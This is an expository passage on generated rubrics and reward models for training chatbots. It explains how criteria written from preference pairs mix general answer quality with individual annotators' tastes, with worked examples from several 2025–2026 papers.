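# Separating objective quality from personal preference in automatically generated evaluation criteria

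## Rubrics, reward models and the two things a preference contains

Automatically generated evaluation criteria are short, checkable statements about an answer, such as "contains no factual errors". One language model writes them so that another can score answers against them. Developers use the scores to compare and train chatbots. Some criteria hold for any reader, while others only record one person's preferences, such as a brief answer or a formal tone. The difference matters most in training, because a chatbot rewarded for matching one person's taste will apply that taste in its answers to everyone else.

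Two techniques supply the training signal. Reward models learn from people's choices, and rubrics put the reasons for a choice into words.

### Preference pairs and reward models

In the older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a human annotator reads a prompt and two answers and labels the one they prefer. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score for a whole answer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

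The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the pairs. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between two scores.

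The formula does not record who made each choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a model fitted this way to everybody's pairs predicts the average opinion and ignores the variation between people. Suppose 51% of an audience prefer the first answer and 49% the second. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the same 49% every time, and one that samples answers in proportion to these shares disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that has access to each person's preference before choosing an answer can do at least as well on average as one that doesn't, and it does better when people prefer different answers.

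### Rubrics and checklists

A reward model's score comes without reasons. A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring an answer, often with weights, and a checklist is its plainer form, usually a list of yes/no items. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c_k the k-th criterion, s the score on that criterion and w_k its weight. The scoring falls to a judge, a language model that applies the criteria to the answer.

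Early versions used one list of criteria for every prompt. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model compares answers against fixed written principles on topics such as truthfulness and violence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each prompt its own rubric and used the resulting score directly as the reward, and current practice largely builds on this. Reinforcement learning already worked well where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics or code, but medical questions have no such program. The paper's formula treats a program's check as a special case, a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

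One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two "Essential" ones require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. The three "Important" ones require an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, a step-by-step calculation, and accurate use of the patient's data. An "Optional" criterion covers the meaning of the base deficit, and a "Pitfall" covers failing to mention the danger of overcorrection. For training, they turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, wording pitfalls so that avoiding one earns credit. The judge decides each item, and the reward is the weight earned divided by the total, here 5.3. An answer that lacks only the step-by-step calculation and the optional remark gets 4.3/5.3,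 or 0.81. In a second variant, the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall, but its rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

Models write the rubrics because paying people to write them at this scale would be too expensive. The medical dataset alone has 20,166 prompts and roughly 155,000 criteria. When the generator had a reference answer to work from, its rubrics worked about as well for training as human-written ones. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, a small model trained on generated rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for one trained on human-written rubrics and 23.9% for one trained on a judge's ratings alone. The score fell to 32.0% when the generator had to determine what counted as a good answer without a reference.

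The practice has since spread. Shan and Shao catalogue rubric methods for text, agents, images and audio. Some newer rubric generators derive their criteria from preference pairs.

The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their generator left room for personal preference from the start. They list factual correctness alongside style and empathy, and ask for an optional criterion on conciseness "if brevity is valued", without specifying by whom. The researchers also tested a fixed rubric of four equally weighted criteria, which require an answer to be free of factual errors, cover every essential part of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. Far more people would defend an answer that isn't concise than one with factual errors.

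### One rating in four parts

To see what such a rubric mixes, take a single rating apart:

rating = person's average leniency + shared value of the answer + personal deviation + noise

Leniency is how generously a person rates answers overall. The shared value is how good people on average find this answer. The personal deviation is how far this person's view of the answer differs from that average, after adjusting for leniency. Noise is the part of the rating that would not recur if the same person rated the same answer again.

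Psychologists have long used this split to study taste. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) estimates the same four components, which it calls judge, stimulus, judge-by-stimulus interaction and error.

Consider three people who rate three answers to one prompt out of ten.

| | A: correct, long | B: correct, brief | C: brief, factual error | Person's average |
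|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Person 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Answer's average | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 |

In the shared part, A and B score the same and C scores four points lower. Person 2's average is a third of a point above the overall average, so leniency alone would produce scores of 7.3, 7.3 and 3.3. Person 2 actually gave 5, 9 and 4, which differ from those scores by about −2.3, +1.7 and +0.7. The long answer, A, scored lower than leniency alone would predict, and the brief answers, B and C, scored higher, which is consistent with a preference for brevity. Persons 1 and 3 deviate in the opposite direction on A and B, by smaller amounts.

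We can now turn the ratings into preference pairs. Person 2 prefers B to A by four points, all of which come from the personal part, because the two answers tie on the shared part. Person 2 also prefers A to C, but by only one point, because the shared part favours A by four points and the personal part favours C by three. The two labels look the same in a dataset, with one answer chosen and one rejected, even though the first reflects only personal taste and the second reflects a difference in general quality that narrowly outweighed personal taste.

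One advantage of paired comparisons is that a rater's leniency cancels out, because the same person rates both answers and only the difference enters the Bradley-Terry formula. On one aesthetic rating task, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 across annotators on a five-point scale, and less variation when annotators made paired choices. Model judges can differ in severity far more than trained people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, two trained human raters differed in average severity by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the spread across a panel of model judges on the same essays was 15–33%. Judges are usually chosen by their correlation with human scores, which does not reveal these differences. The audit also found that judges were too kind to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones, though it treats its largest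 estimates as upper bounds. Subtracting a single leniency figure per judge does not remove this distortion, so it is counted among the "personal" deviations even though it is not a preference.

Pairwise comparisons also lose the strength of a preference. Two of the three people choose A over B, so a pooled Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three labels scores A higher by ln 2, about 0.69, even though the average ratings tie. Person 2's four-point preference for B counts as one vote, the same as each of the two-point preferences for A.

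The fixed four-line rubric does even worse on this example. If a judge finds all three answers complete and useful, A fails only on conciseness and C only on correctness, so each scores 0.75 and B scores 1. But nobody in the table ranks A and C equally. Even person 2, who seems to prefer brevity, ranks A, the long correct answer, above C, the short wrong one.

### Why each person has to answer twice

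The +1.7 for B might reflect taste or a careless click. With one rating per answer, we see only the sum of deviation and noise, and any split between them fits the data equally well. A second round of ratings separates them. If person 2 gives 5, 9 and 4 again a week later, it is reasonable to read the deviations as a preference. If they give 8, 6 and 3, most of the first pattern was noise. Across many people and answers, the covariance between the two rounds of deviations estimates how much of the variation is stable, because independent noise does not carry over between rounds.

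Leder and colleagues collected ratings this way, having 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Half the women rated by their own taste and half by what they thought others would like. In the own-taste group, stable personal deviation made up 46.5% of the variance for paintings and noise 22.6%. A single session would have combined these into one share of about 69%, a third of it noise. For faces, the personal share was only 25.7% and the shared part was 44.7%. How personal a judgment is depends heavily on what people are judging, and neither personal share transfers to chatbot answers.

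A simpler check compares raters' agreement with their own earlier ratings to their agreement with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* treats the first correlation as the upper limit on the second. For how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked, the two were close, at 0.87 and 0.79. For dominance they were 0.62 and 0.37, so personal taste could play a much larger part in those ratings.

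*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices between two answers, the standard form of preference data, determine only the average direction of preference. An even split between A and B could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B, or that nobody has a preference but everyone has to pick because there is no "no preference" button. Collecting more of the same data can't distinguish these cases, but they call for different responses. The first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalising, and the third for asking again.

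Repeats by the same annotator break part of the tie. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ/2

where τ is the persistent part of the disagreement, the variance between people in their stable leanings. Among coin-flippers, both kinds of disagreement occur half the time and the gap is zero. In the divided population, two people still disagree half the time but nobody ever disagrees with themselves, so the gap is 0.5 and τ takes its maximum of 1. The indifferent population looks like the coin-flippers even after repeats, and only an option to abstain tells those two apart.

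The proof assumes that, given a person's stable leaning, their second answer is independent of their first. Someone who remembers their first choice and sticks to it would break that assumption and make noise look like taste. The paper's experiments don't test the assumption because they are simulations built on the same model. It is easier to show that the noise is real. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent for the researchers to use.

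A deviation that persists in the repeat may still not be a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) expect a genuine preference to be stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the person actually chooses, and fit with their related attitudes. In their example, one annotator reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Each may answer with perfect consistency. Clearer instructions would fix this, whereas a personalised reward model would preserve the misunderstanding.

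From here on, personal preference means a stable difference between one person's judgments and other people's where neither is mistaken. Repeating the judgments can show that the difference is stable, but not that neither side is mistaken, because a reader who overlooks the error in answer C will probably overlook it again next week.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The labels "objective" and "subjective" are ambiguous when applied to the shared and personal parts of a preference. A criterion may be called objective because evidence can settle it, because most people agree on it, or because the prompt demands it, and often only some of these are true.

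A criterion is verifiable when evidence outside the reader decides it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reserve "subjectivity" for judgments that have no unique objective truth, and they warn that disagreement alone does not establish it. Their data support the warning. When two model judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but on factual accuracy in only 64.2%, even though factual accuracy can be checked objectively.

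Agreement without verification is just as common. Listeners share many impressions of which voices sound trustworthy, but Lavan and Sutherland (2024) note in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* that many such impressions have no clear link to any ground truth. In the three-person example, suppose the error in C is plausible and nobody spots it. All three people might then rate C at 8 or 9, and the decomposition would count those high ratings as shared value. Adding annotators who miss the same error would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

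Requirements of the prompt differ from both general quality and personal preference. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks the model, in the role of a museum curator, to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric tags "exactly five" as a "Hard Rule" and avoiding unnecessary detail as a "Principle", and these tags mark priority. The rule of five applies to anyone who sends that prompt because the prompt asks for five, even though five is no better than six by any general standard. Another Hard Rule is that the answer convey intrigue and mystery, which the prompt also asks for but nobody can verify by counting.

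General quality means whatever makes an answer better by standards that do not depend on who is asking. It covers what evidence can settle, what the prompt requires, and shared standards that hold up under examination. Agreement among raters is evidence of general quality, but sometimes poor evidence. The wording of a criterion is also not enough to classify it as general quality or personal taste. Anyone can check whether an answer is under 100 words, but this criterion belongs to general quality only if the prompt sets that limit. Otherwise it reflects a taste that one person or many may have. A rubric generator can find the limit in the prompt, but it cannot infer from a prompt and two answers how many other people would have chosen the shorter one.

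## How generated criteria come to mix quality and taste

A generator that works from preference pairs takes a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer an annotator chose, and writes criteria that the chosen answer meets and the rejected one fails. Any difference between the two answers can become a criterion, whether or not the annotator cared about it.

### From a preference pair to a rubric

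Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, used this approach to build a large public collection of prompts and rubrics from existing datasets of paired answers. They describe the labels as human, but many came from models or programs. GPT-4 produced the scores in UltraFeedback, one of the larger datasets, as Xie, Huang and colleagues note in *Auto-Rubric* (2025). For science and medicine, two existing reward models ranked the answers. For one instruction-following dataset, programs checked whether an answer met every constraint in the prompt. A label may therefore reflect a model's preferences rather than a person's.

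GPT-4.1 Mini then read each prompt with its labelled answers and wrote a rubric in three steps. It first tagged every explicit requirement in the prompt, such as a length limit, as a "hard rule". Next it listed all the concrete reasons why the chosen answer was better. Finally it restated each reason as a "universal principle" of good communication, reasoning or teaching, without any names or facts from the topic. In one example from the instructions, the observation that an answer correctly called Zeus a myth can be kept only as a principle about factual accuracy. The instructions include no third tag for reasons that reflect only one reader's taste.

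Next, a label-consistency filter has a judge read the prompt, the whole rubric and both answers, and pick the better answer. The rubric is kept if the pick matches the label. When a prompt has more than two ranked answers, the judge compares every pair, and the rubric is kept if at least half of the picks are correct. Four answers make six comparisons, so three correct picks are enough, but only those three comparisons go into the training data.

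Liu, Xu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write rubrics from the prompt alone. They trained a second copy to judge answers using a rubric. Together the two averaged 70.1% accuracy across a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training and 61.7% for the best competitor of similar size. Accuracy here means how often they picked the labelled answer, so a criterion can raise the score by capturing either quality or a common taste.

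### What the filter tests

Take the three answers from the earlier example and three criteria that a generator might write for them.

| | A: correct, long | B: correct, brief | C: brief, factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no factual errors | pass | pass | fail |
| Gives full detail | pass | fail | fail |
| Is brief | fail | pass | pass |

Person 1 prefers A to C. A meets both "contains no factual errors" and "gives full detail", and C meets neither. A judge using either criterion, or both, will therefore pick A, so the filter keeps both. Because the filter only tests whether the rubric predicts the label, it can't show why person 1 chose A. Person 1 may have cared only about the error and never noticed the difference in length.

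Comparing B with C would have separated the two explanations. Both answers are brief, so a preference for detail can't explain why all three people prefer B to C. The filter doesn't search for matched answers like these and only checks whether a rubric reproduces the labels on the answers it was written from.

Because the judge sees the whole rubric at once, a criterion that favors the wrong answer can still get through. Suppose the generator adds "is brief" to person 1's rubric. A now meets two of the three criteria and C meets one, so a judge that counts them still picks A. Testing the criteria one at a time would remove "is brief" but keep "gives full detail", the mistake that is harder to catch. The judge may also ignore the rubric. If it spots the error in C without the rubric's help, it will pick A whatever the criteria. A judge that guessed would let half of all rubrics through.

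Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *CDRRM* that individual criteria often make little difference. Most of the rubrics they examined in existing data had at least seven criteria. When they deleted up to three at random and retrained the reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from a baseline of 95.65%. They rightly treat this as a sign of redundancy. It also suggests that checking the final verdict will rarely reveal one bad criterion among seven.

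The paper's own method, CDRRM, compares the answers more carefully. A model first profiles each answer on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and quotes the words in the prompt and the answer that support each judgment. A larger model then turns the differences into a short rubric, which goes through the same kind of filter. An untrained judge averaged 85.8% across three benchmarks with these rubrics, against 79.0% with rubrics that the larger model wrote in one step. The quotations prove only that the answers differ. The annotator may have chosen for some other reason, although the paper describes the profiles as isolating the causal factors behind a preference.

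In one of the paper's own cases, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a marketing company. The chosen answer is one complete paragraph, while the rejected one is long, full of headings and bullet points, and breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's generator produced two hard rules: the summary must not be cut off, and it must not include headings or bullet points that nobody requested. Any reader would object to a summary that is cut off, but the rule about formatting is more doubtful, since plenty of executive summaries have headings and the prompt doesn't forbid them. As with person 1's choice of A over C, the answers differ in two ways, and we can't tell from a single label which one mattered. CDRRM's generator is also given both answers when in use, so it can write a criterion for any difference it finds, whereas the OpenRubrics generator is given only the prompt.

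*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to generated images and adds a repair loop. A model writes five rubrics for each pair, a verifier checks each against the label, and a rubric that fails gets up to five rewrites. About 87% pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% are discarded. The paper calls the check a weak safeguard, and it must be, given how few rubrics it rejects for good. If an annotator clicked the wrong image, the loop would keep rewriting until the rubric justified the click. If more than about 4% of labels reflect taste or carelessness, the surviving rubrics must include explanations for some of them.

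A language model then merges the surviving rubrics into one rubric per task. The published rubric for images includes criteria for correct spelling and plausible anatomy. It also includes criteria for harmonious colours and "natural imperfections" such as dust, scratches and frayed edges, which would annoy someone who wants a clean product photo. Each criterion may have started as an explanation of a single choice, but after the merge it applies to every image.

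Xie, Huang and colleagues, whose text method came first, explicitly state the assumption behind merging, which is that the criteria behind human preferences generalise well from one prompt to another. They build a shared rubric from only 70 preference pairs. They represent each candidate criterion's meaning as a vector, then repeatedly add the candidate that most increases the volume the chosen vectors span. This favours criteria that differ from those already chosen, regardless of how often they occur. A criterion that turned up in fifty pairs gets one place, and one that turned up only once may get a place too. The resulting rubric is varied, but it doesn't show how many people share each criterion.

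The same paper proposes a measure that comes closer. It calculates how often each criterion picks the answer labelled as better, counting only the test pairs where no other criterion separates the answers. If the labels come from many people, a taste that divides readers evenly should score near 50%, other things being equal, which would expose it. A taste that 70% of readers share would score about 70%, and so might a quality criterion that a judge applies unreliably.

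### Leakage in two directions

Mixing quality and taste causes different errors depending on whom the rubric is for. In a rubric meant for everyone, one annotator's taste can become a criterion for all. For example, Person 1's choice of A over C produces "gives full detail", which the abstraction step turns into a principle of good communication. Readers of the finished rubric can't tell that this principle came from one person's choice.

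Training a generator on many rubrics reduces this somewhat. Because the OpenRubrics generator receives only prompts, it can't link a taste to a particular annotator, and rare tastes should mostly disappear, but common ones won't. The generator runs at temperature zero, so it always takes the most likely next word. If 60% of the rubrics for similar prompts reward detail and 40% reward brevity, its rubrics will tend to reward detail every time. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may carry biases from the underlying models and datasets, particularly where criteria are subjective or depend on culture.

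Quality criteria can also end up in a rubric meant to capture one person's taste. Person 2 also chose A over C, so the generator has the same two answers and the same label to explain, and can produce the same two criteria. Person 2 does want an answer that "contains no factual errors", but so does everyone else, so that criterion doesn't help personalise the rubric. "Gives full detail" records a taste that person 2 doesn't have, because they like brief answers and picked the long one only because of the error in C. P-CHECK, a method for writing personal checklists, starts from the problem that preference pairs mix objective errors with subjective dislikes.

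Person 2's choice of B over A would reveal the mistake, because "gives full detail" predicts a choice of A. But the label-consistency filter tests a rubric only on the answers to the prompt it was written for, so the rubric is never checked against Person 2's choice.

### Hard rules and principles

OpenRubrics sorts its criteria by where they came from. Hard rules come from the prompt, and principles come from the contrast between answers. This doesn't separate objective criteria from subjective ones, because a principle can be either. The paper's examples of principles include sound reasoning, factuality and a coherent style, and nearly everyone wants the first two. In person 1's rubric, "contains no factual errors" and "gives full detail" would both be tagged as principles.

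In one of the paper's cases, the prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric contains three hard rules, all from the prompt, and five principles, including "avoid unnecessary elaboration". That principle goes beyond the paragraph limit, and a reader who enjoys rich description might well reject it. The limit binds every answer to that prompt, like the five artifacts in the museum example, but it may only be the prompt writer's taste, so a hard rule can also begin as a taste. Almost everybody can share a principle, even though it isn't a hard rule.

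The judge's instructions use the words "objective" and "subjective". They require the judge to pick one "gatekeeper" criterion that it can verify without opinion, such as a word limit or a required format, and they exclude criteria like "be creative" or "use a professional tone". This works well in the character case, where the rubric-based judge rejected a longer answer that broke the paragraph limit, while two competing judge models preferred it. But most of the example gatekeepers concern form, so a judge that follows them closely is more likely to reject an answer for an extra paragraph than for a plausible factual error.

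CDRRM uses the same tag more loosely. It labels its rule against headings a hard rule, even though the prompt never mentions headings. A developer who kept only the hard rules, hoping to remove taste, would keep the headings rule and could lose the principle about factual errors.

### The assumption of one true label

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of what makes a set of criteria good. Each criterion should be informative, meaning that it helps identify the better answer. Together, the criteria should be comprehensive, covering the various ways answers differ in quality, without being redundant.

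The theory gives each pair of answers a true label Y, which is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. Criterion k produces its own verdict, Ŷ_k. On average this verdict equals μ_k when Y is +1 and −μ_k when Y is −1, where μ_k is positive and measures the criterion's edge over guessing. Whatever the label doesn't explain is noise:

Z_k = Ŷ_k − μ_k Y

The judge adds up the verdicts with weights w. If the noise is well behaved and has the same covariance Σ for both labels, the chance of a wrong overall verdict has an upper bound:

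P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The numerator grows with the criteria's combined edge, and the denominator grows when their errors are large or occur together. For ten equally weighted criteria, each with an edge of 0.4 and a noise variance of 1, the bound is exp(−0.8), or about 45%, if their errors are independent. If the errors of every two criteria correlate at 0.5, as might happen when all ten ask for clarity in different words, the bound rises to about 86%, close to the 92% for a single criterion.

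Shen and colleagues turn this into a procedure. A model proposes criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. It also drops criteria that overlap. On average, the number of criteria grows from about seven to about twenty. A weighting step then reduces the influence of criteria that answers tend to pass or fail together. With GPT-4o as the judge, the full procedure raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and from 67.1% to 73.7% on a benchmark of human choices between chatbot answers.

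It is reasonable to assume one true label for a mathematics problem, but not for A against B in our example, where persons 1 and 3 would give Y = +1 and person 2 would give −1. Suppose that "gives full detail" has an edge of +0.5 for 60% of people and −0.5 for the other 40%. Its edge in the pooled data is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or +0.1. Under the theory, it counts as a slightly informative criterion for everybody, although it points the wrong way for 40% of people. If all the labels come from one person who likes detail, the edge is +0.5, and the formula gives the same result as it would for a quality criterion with that edge.

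This model can represent personal taste only in its noise term, Z_k. In the paper, Z_k includes systematic mismatch as well as randomness. But a person's stable taste does not average out over more of their judgments, as ordinary noise would. The weighting step doesn't help either, because it shrinks the combined influence of criteria that often pass and fail together, such as "Is brief", "has no preamble" and "uses few headings", even for a reader who cares about all three.

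The results fit this reading, though they don't prove it. The procedure gained 17.7 points on JudgeBench but only 6.6 on the human choices. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gains were 7.4 and 4.0. A single true label suits JudgeBench better than it suits the human choices, but the two also differ in other ways, including how well the judges did without rubrics.

Shen and colleagues discard criteria that favour the answers of a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. This filter doesn't use annotators' labels, so it excludes the taste of any individual annotator. It could still retain criteria that reflect GPT-4o's style, because a criterion that rewards how GPT-4o usually formats an answer would pass.

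### Criteria written from the prompt alone

The simplest way to keep an annotator's taste out of a rubric is to write the rubric before anyone looks at the answers. Without a choice to explain, the generator can't turn the annotator's reasons into criteria. It has to rely on the prompt and on its own expectations of a good answer. (The OpenRubrics generator gets only part of this protection, because it sees no answers in use but learned from rubrics that explained labels.)

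When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics from the prompt alone, its accuracy as a judge on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one. Including sample answers in the generator's input, without indicating which was better, raised accuracy to 66.8%. On the human choices, neither kind of rubric made the judge more accurate than it was without one.

People do much better from the same starting point. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 preference pairs from existing benchmarks and had experts write a rubric for each from the instruction alone. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria both supported and removing any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Each final rubric had two to ten yes/no items. The researchers then gave each judge no rubric, a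 rubric it had written itself, or the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models tested were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points and for most by about 27. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed around 57% as it sampled more, but rose to 75.4% with just two randomly picked human criteria and to 85.3% with eight.

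A smaller study tested whether the models were writing poor criteria or applying good ones badly. Two people judged 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric. They picked the labelled answer 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%. The criteria were the main problem, since people also did much worse with the generated ones. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the generated rubrics misled people or just failed to help.

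Part of the problem is that the generated rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria also matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated", which is too strong. Their matching rule rejects any criterion that is noticeably broader than its human counterpart, and an extra criterion may be sensible. In a separate analysis, another model rated how necessary each criterion was. It put 17.9% of generated criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of human ones.

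Some of these additions look like habits of the generating model. One prompt asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB and handles "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this and define a workable subset. The generated rubric instead requires particular libraries and a design pattern that the user didn't request. A judge using the generated rubric rejected the answer that stated the limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything. The generator had seen no annotator's choices, so the preference for certain tools came from the model and could recur in every rubric on similar prompts.

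The 27-point gap probably overstates the difference on everyday prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the rejected answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, two of the judges in the table did worse than chance, as we would expect if the pairs were selected to mislead them. The benchmark's "OpenRubrics" entry is a prompted imitation, so the gap doesn't measure the trained generator.

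The human rubrics also contain contestable choices. One user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate and forbids any calculation based on a guess. The generated rubric rewards correct arithmetic on an assumed rate, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. Asking is safer, and the reviewer evidently considered this requirement objective. But some people would prefer a rough figure at a stated 3% to another question, and the human rubric marks that answer down even for them.

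## How the mixture distorts reward models and personalised feedback

Mixing quality with taste also distorts reward models and tests of personalisation. A reward model trained on everyone's labels fails to capture conflicting tastes and learns to score the most common ones as quality. A personalised model may do well on a test of its user's preferences only because it picks the answer that is better overall.

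### Opposite tastes in one score

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. A reward model trained on both users' preferences gives the two answers nearly the same score, which serves neither user.

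Uneven splits cause a different problem. Suppose two answers have the same content, and each annotator values their favourite style at 2 points more than the other. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each annotator then picks that style 88% of the time. A pooled reward model learns only from the combined choices:

| Annotators who like formal answers | Choices that go to the formal answer | Pooled score, formal minus casual |
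|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 65% | +0.63 |
| 100% | 88% | +2 |

In the middle row, formality scores 0.63 points, although most annotators value it at +2 and the rest at −2. A mild preference shared by every annotator would produce the same score.

If the formal answer contains a factual error and every annotator takes off one point for it, the 70% who like formal answers still prefer it by 1 point, while the other 30% now prefer the casual answer by 3. Annotators choose the formal answer about 53% of the time, so the pooled model scores it 0.10 higher than the correct one because the majority's taste outweighs the error.

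Training can magnify such small gaps. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its starting behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of that trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot starts out formal half the time, a gap of 0.63 makes it formal 65% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 5. At the higher setting, the 30% who like casual answers almost never get one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that these losses accumulate for people in the minority on several tastes at once. If three unrelated tastes each split 70 to 30, a chatbot that always follows the majority suits only 34%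 of people on all three.

When there are more than two answers, the pooled score also favours compromise. Halpern and colleagues consider an idealised reward model that has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. It ranks answers by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank three answers as formal, plain, casual, and the other 49 rank them as plain, casual, formal. The formal answer beats each rival with 51 annotators, so its average win rate is 0.51. The plain answer beats the formal one with 49 annotators and the casual one with all 100, so its average is 0.745 and it comes first. A reward model can therefore learn to treat blandness as a form of quality, even though 51 of the 100 annotators prefer the formal answer.

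Before training, many developers replace several annotators' votes with the majority's choice, which discards the size of the split. The 65% in the table then becomes 100%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that without this replacement, the disagreement only shrinks the margin between the two scores, and the model does not represent it as uncertainty.

Real reward models often don't produce even the tie that cancellation predicts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares alternative answers to open-ended questions. Annotators often preferred different answers but rated them about equally on average, yet reward models gave those answers diverging scores. The models' scores also matched people's ratings less closely where people disagreed with each other. Such near-ties may be common. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the answers to each of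 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of them accepted more than one answer. If a reward model has to rank those answers, its ranking will often reflect taste.

### Credit for recognising a better answer

Personalised systems have the reverse problem. In the earlier three-person example, everyone prefers B to C, which contains an error. A model can therefore predict person 2's choice without knowing anything about person 2, and a test of personalisation still counts the prediction as a success.

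Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from a benchmark built on data from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025). *LaMP-QA* uses posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a title, which serves as the question, and a longer description of what the asker wants to know. A language model filtered out purely factual questions and extracted criteria from the remaining descriptions. The system under test sees the title and the asker's earlier posts, which form the user profile, but not the description. A judge then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each criterion.

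The criteria come from one post, so they reflect what the asker needed at the time as well as any lasting preferences. If the system had seen the whole post, many of the criteria would be requirements of the prompt, like the five artifacts in the museum example. LaMP-QA therefore partly measures how well a system guesses the hidden part of a question.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) turned 2,830 of these questions, each from a different user, into preference pairs for testing reward models. Gemini 3 Flash was shown the user's past posts and wrote both answers, each within 100 words. The instructions for the chosen answer listed the user's criteria as things the user expects to see, while those for the rejected answer listed them as things the user does not expect and told the model to avoid them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two answers have equally high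 general quality and differ "exclusively" in how well they fit the user.

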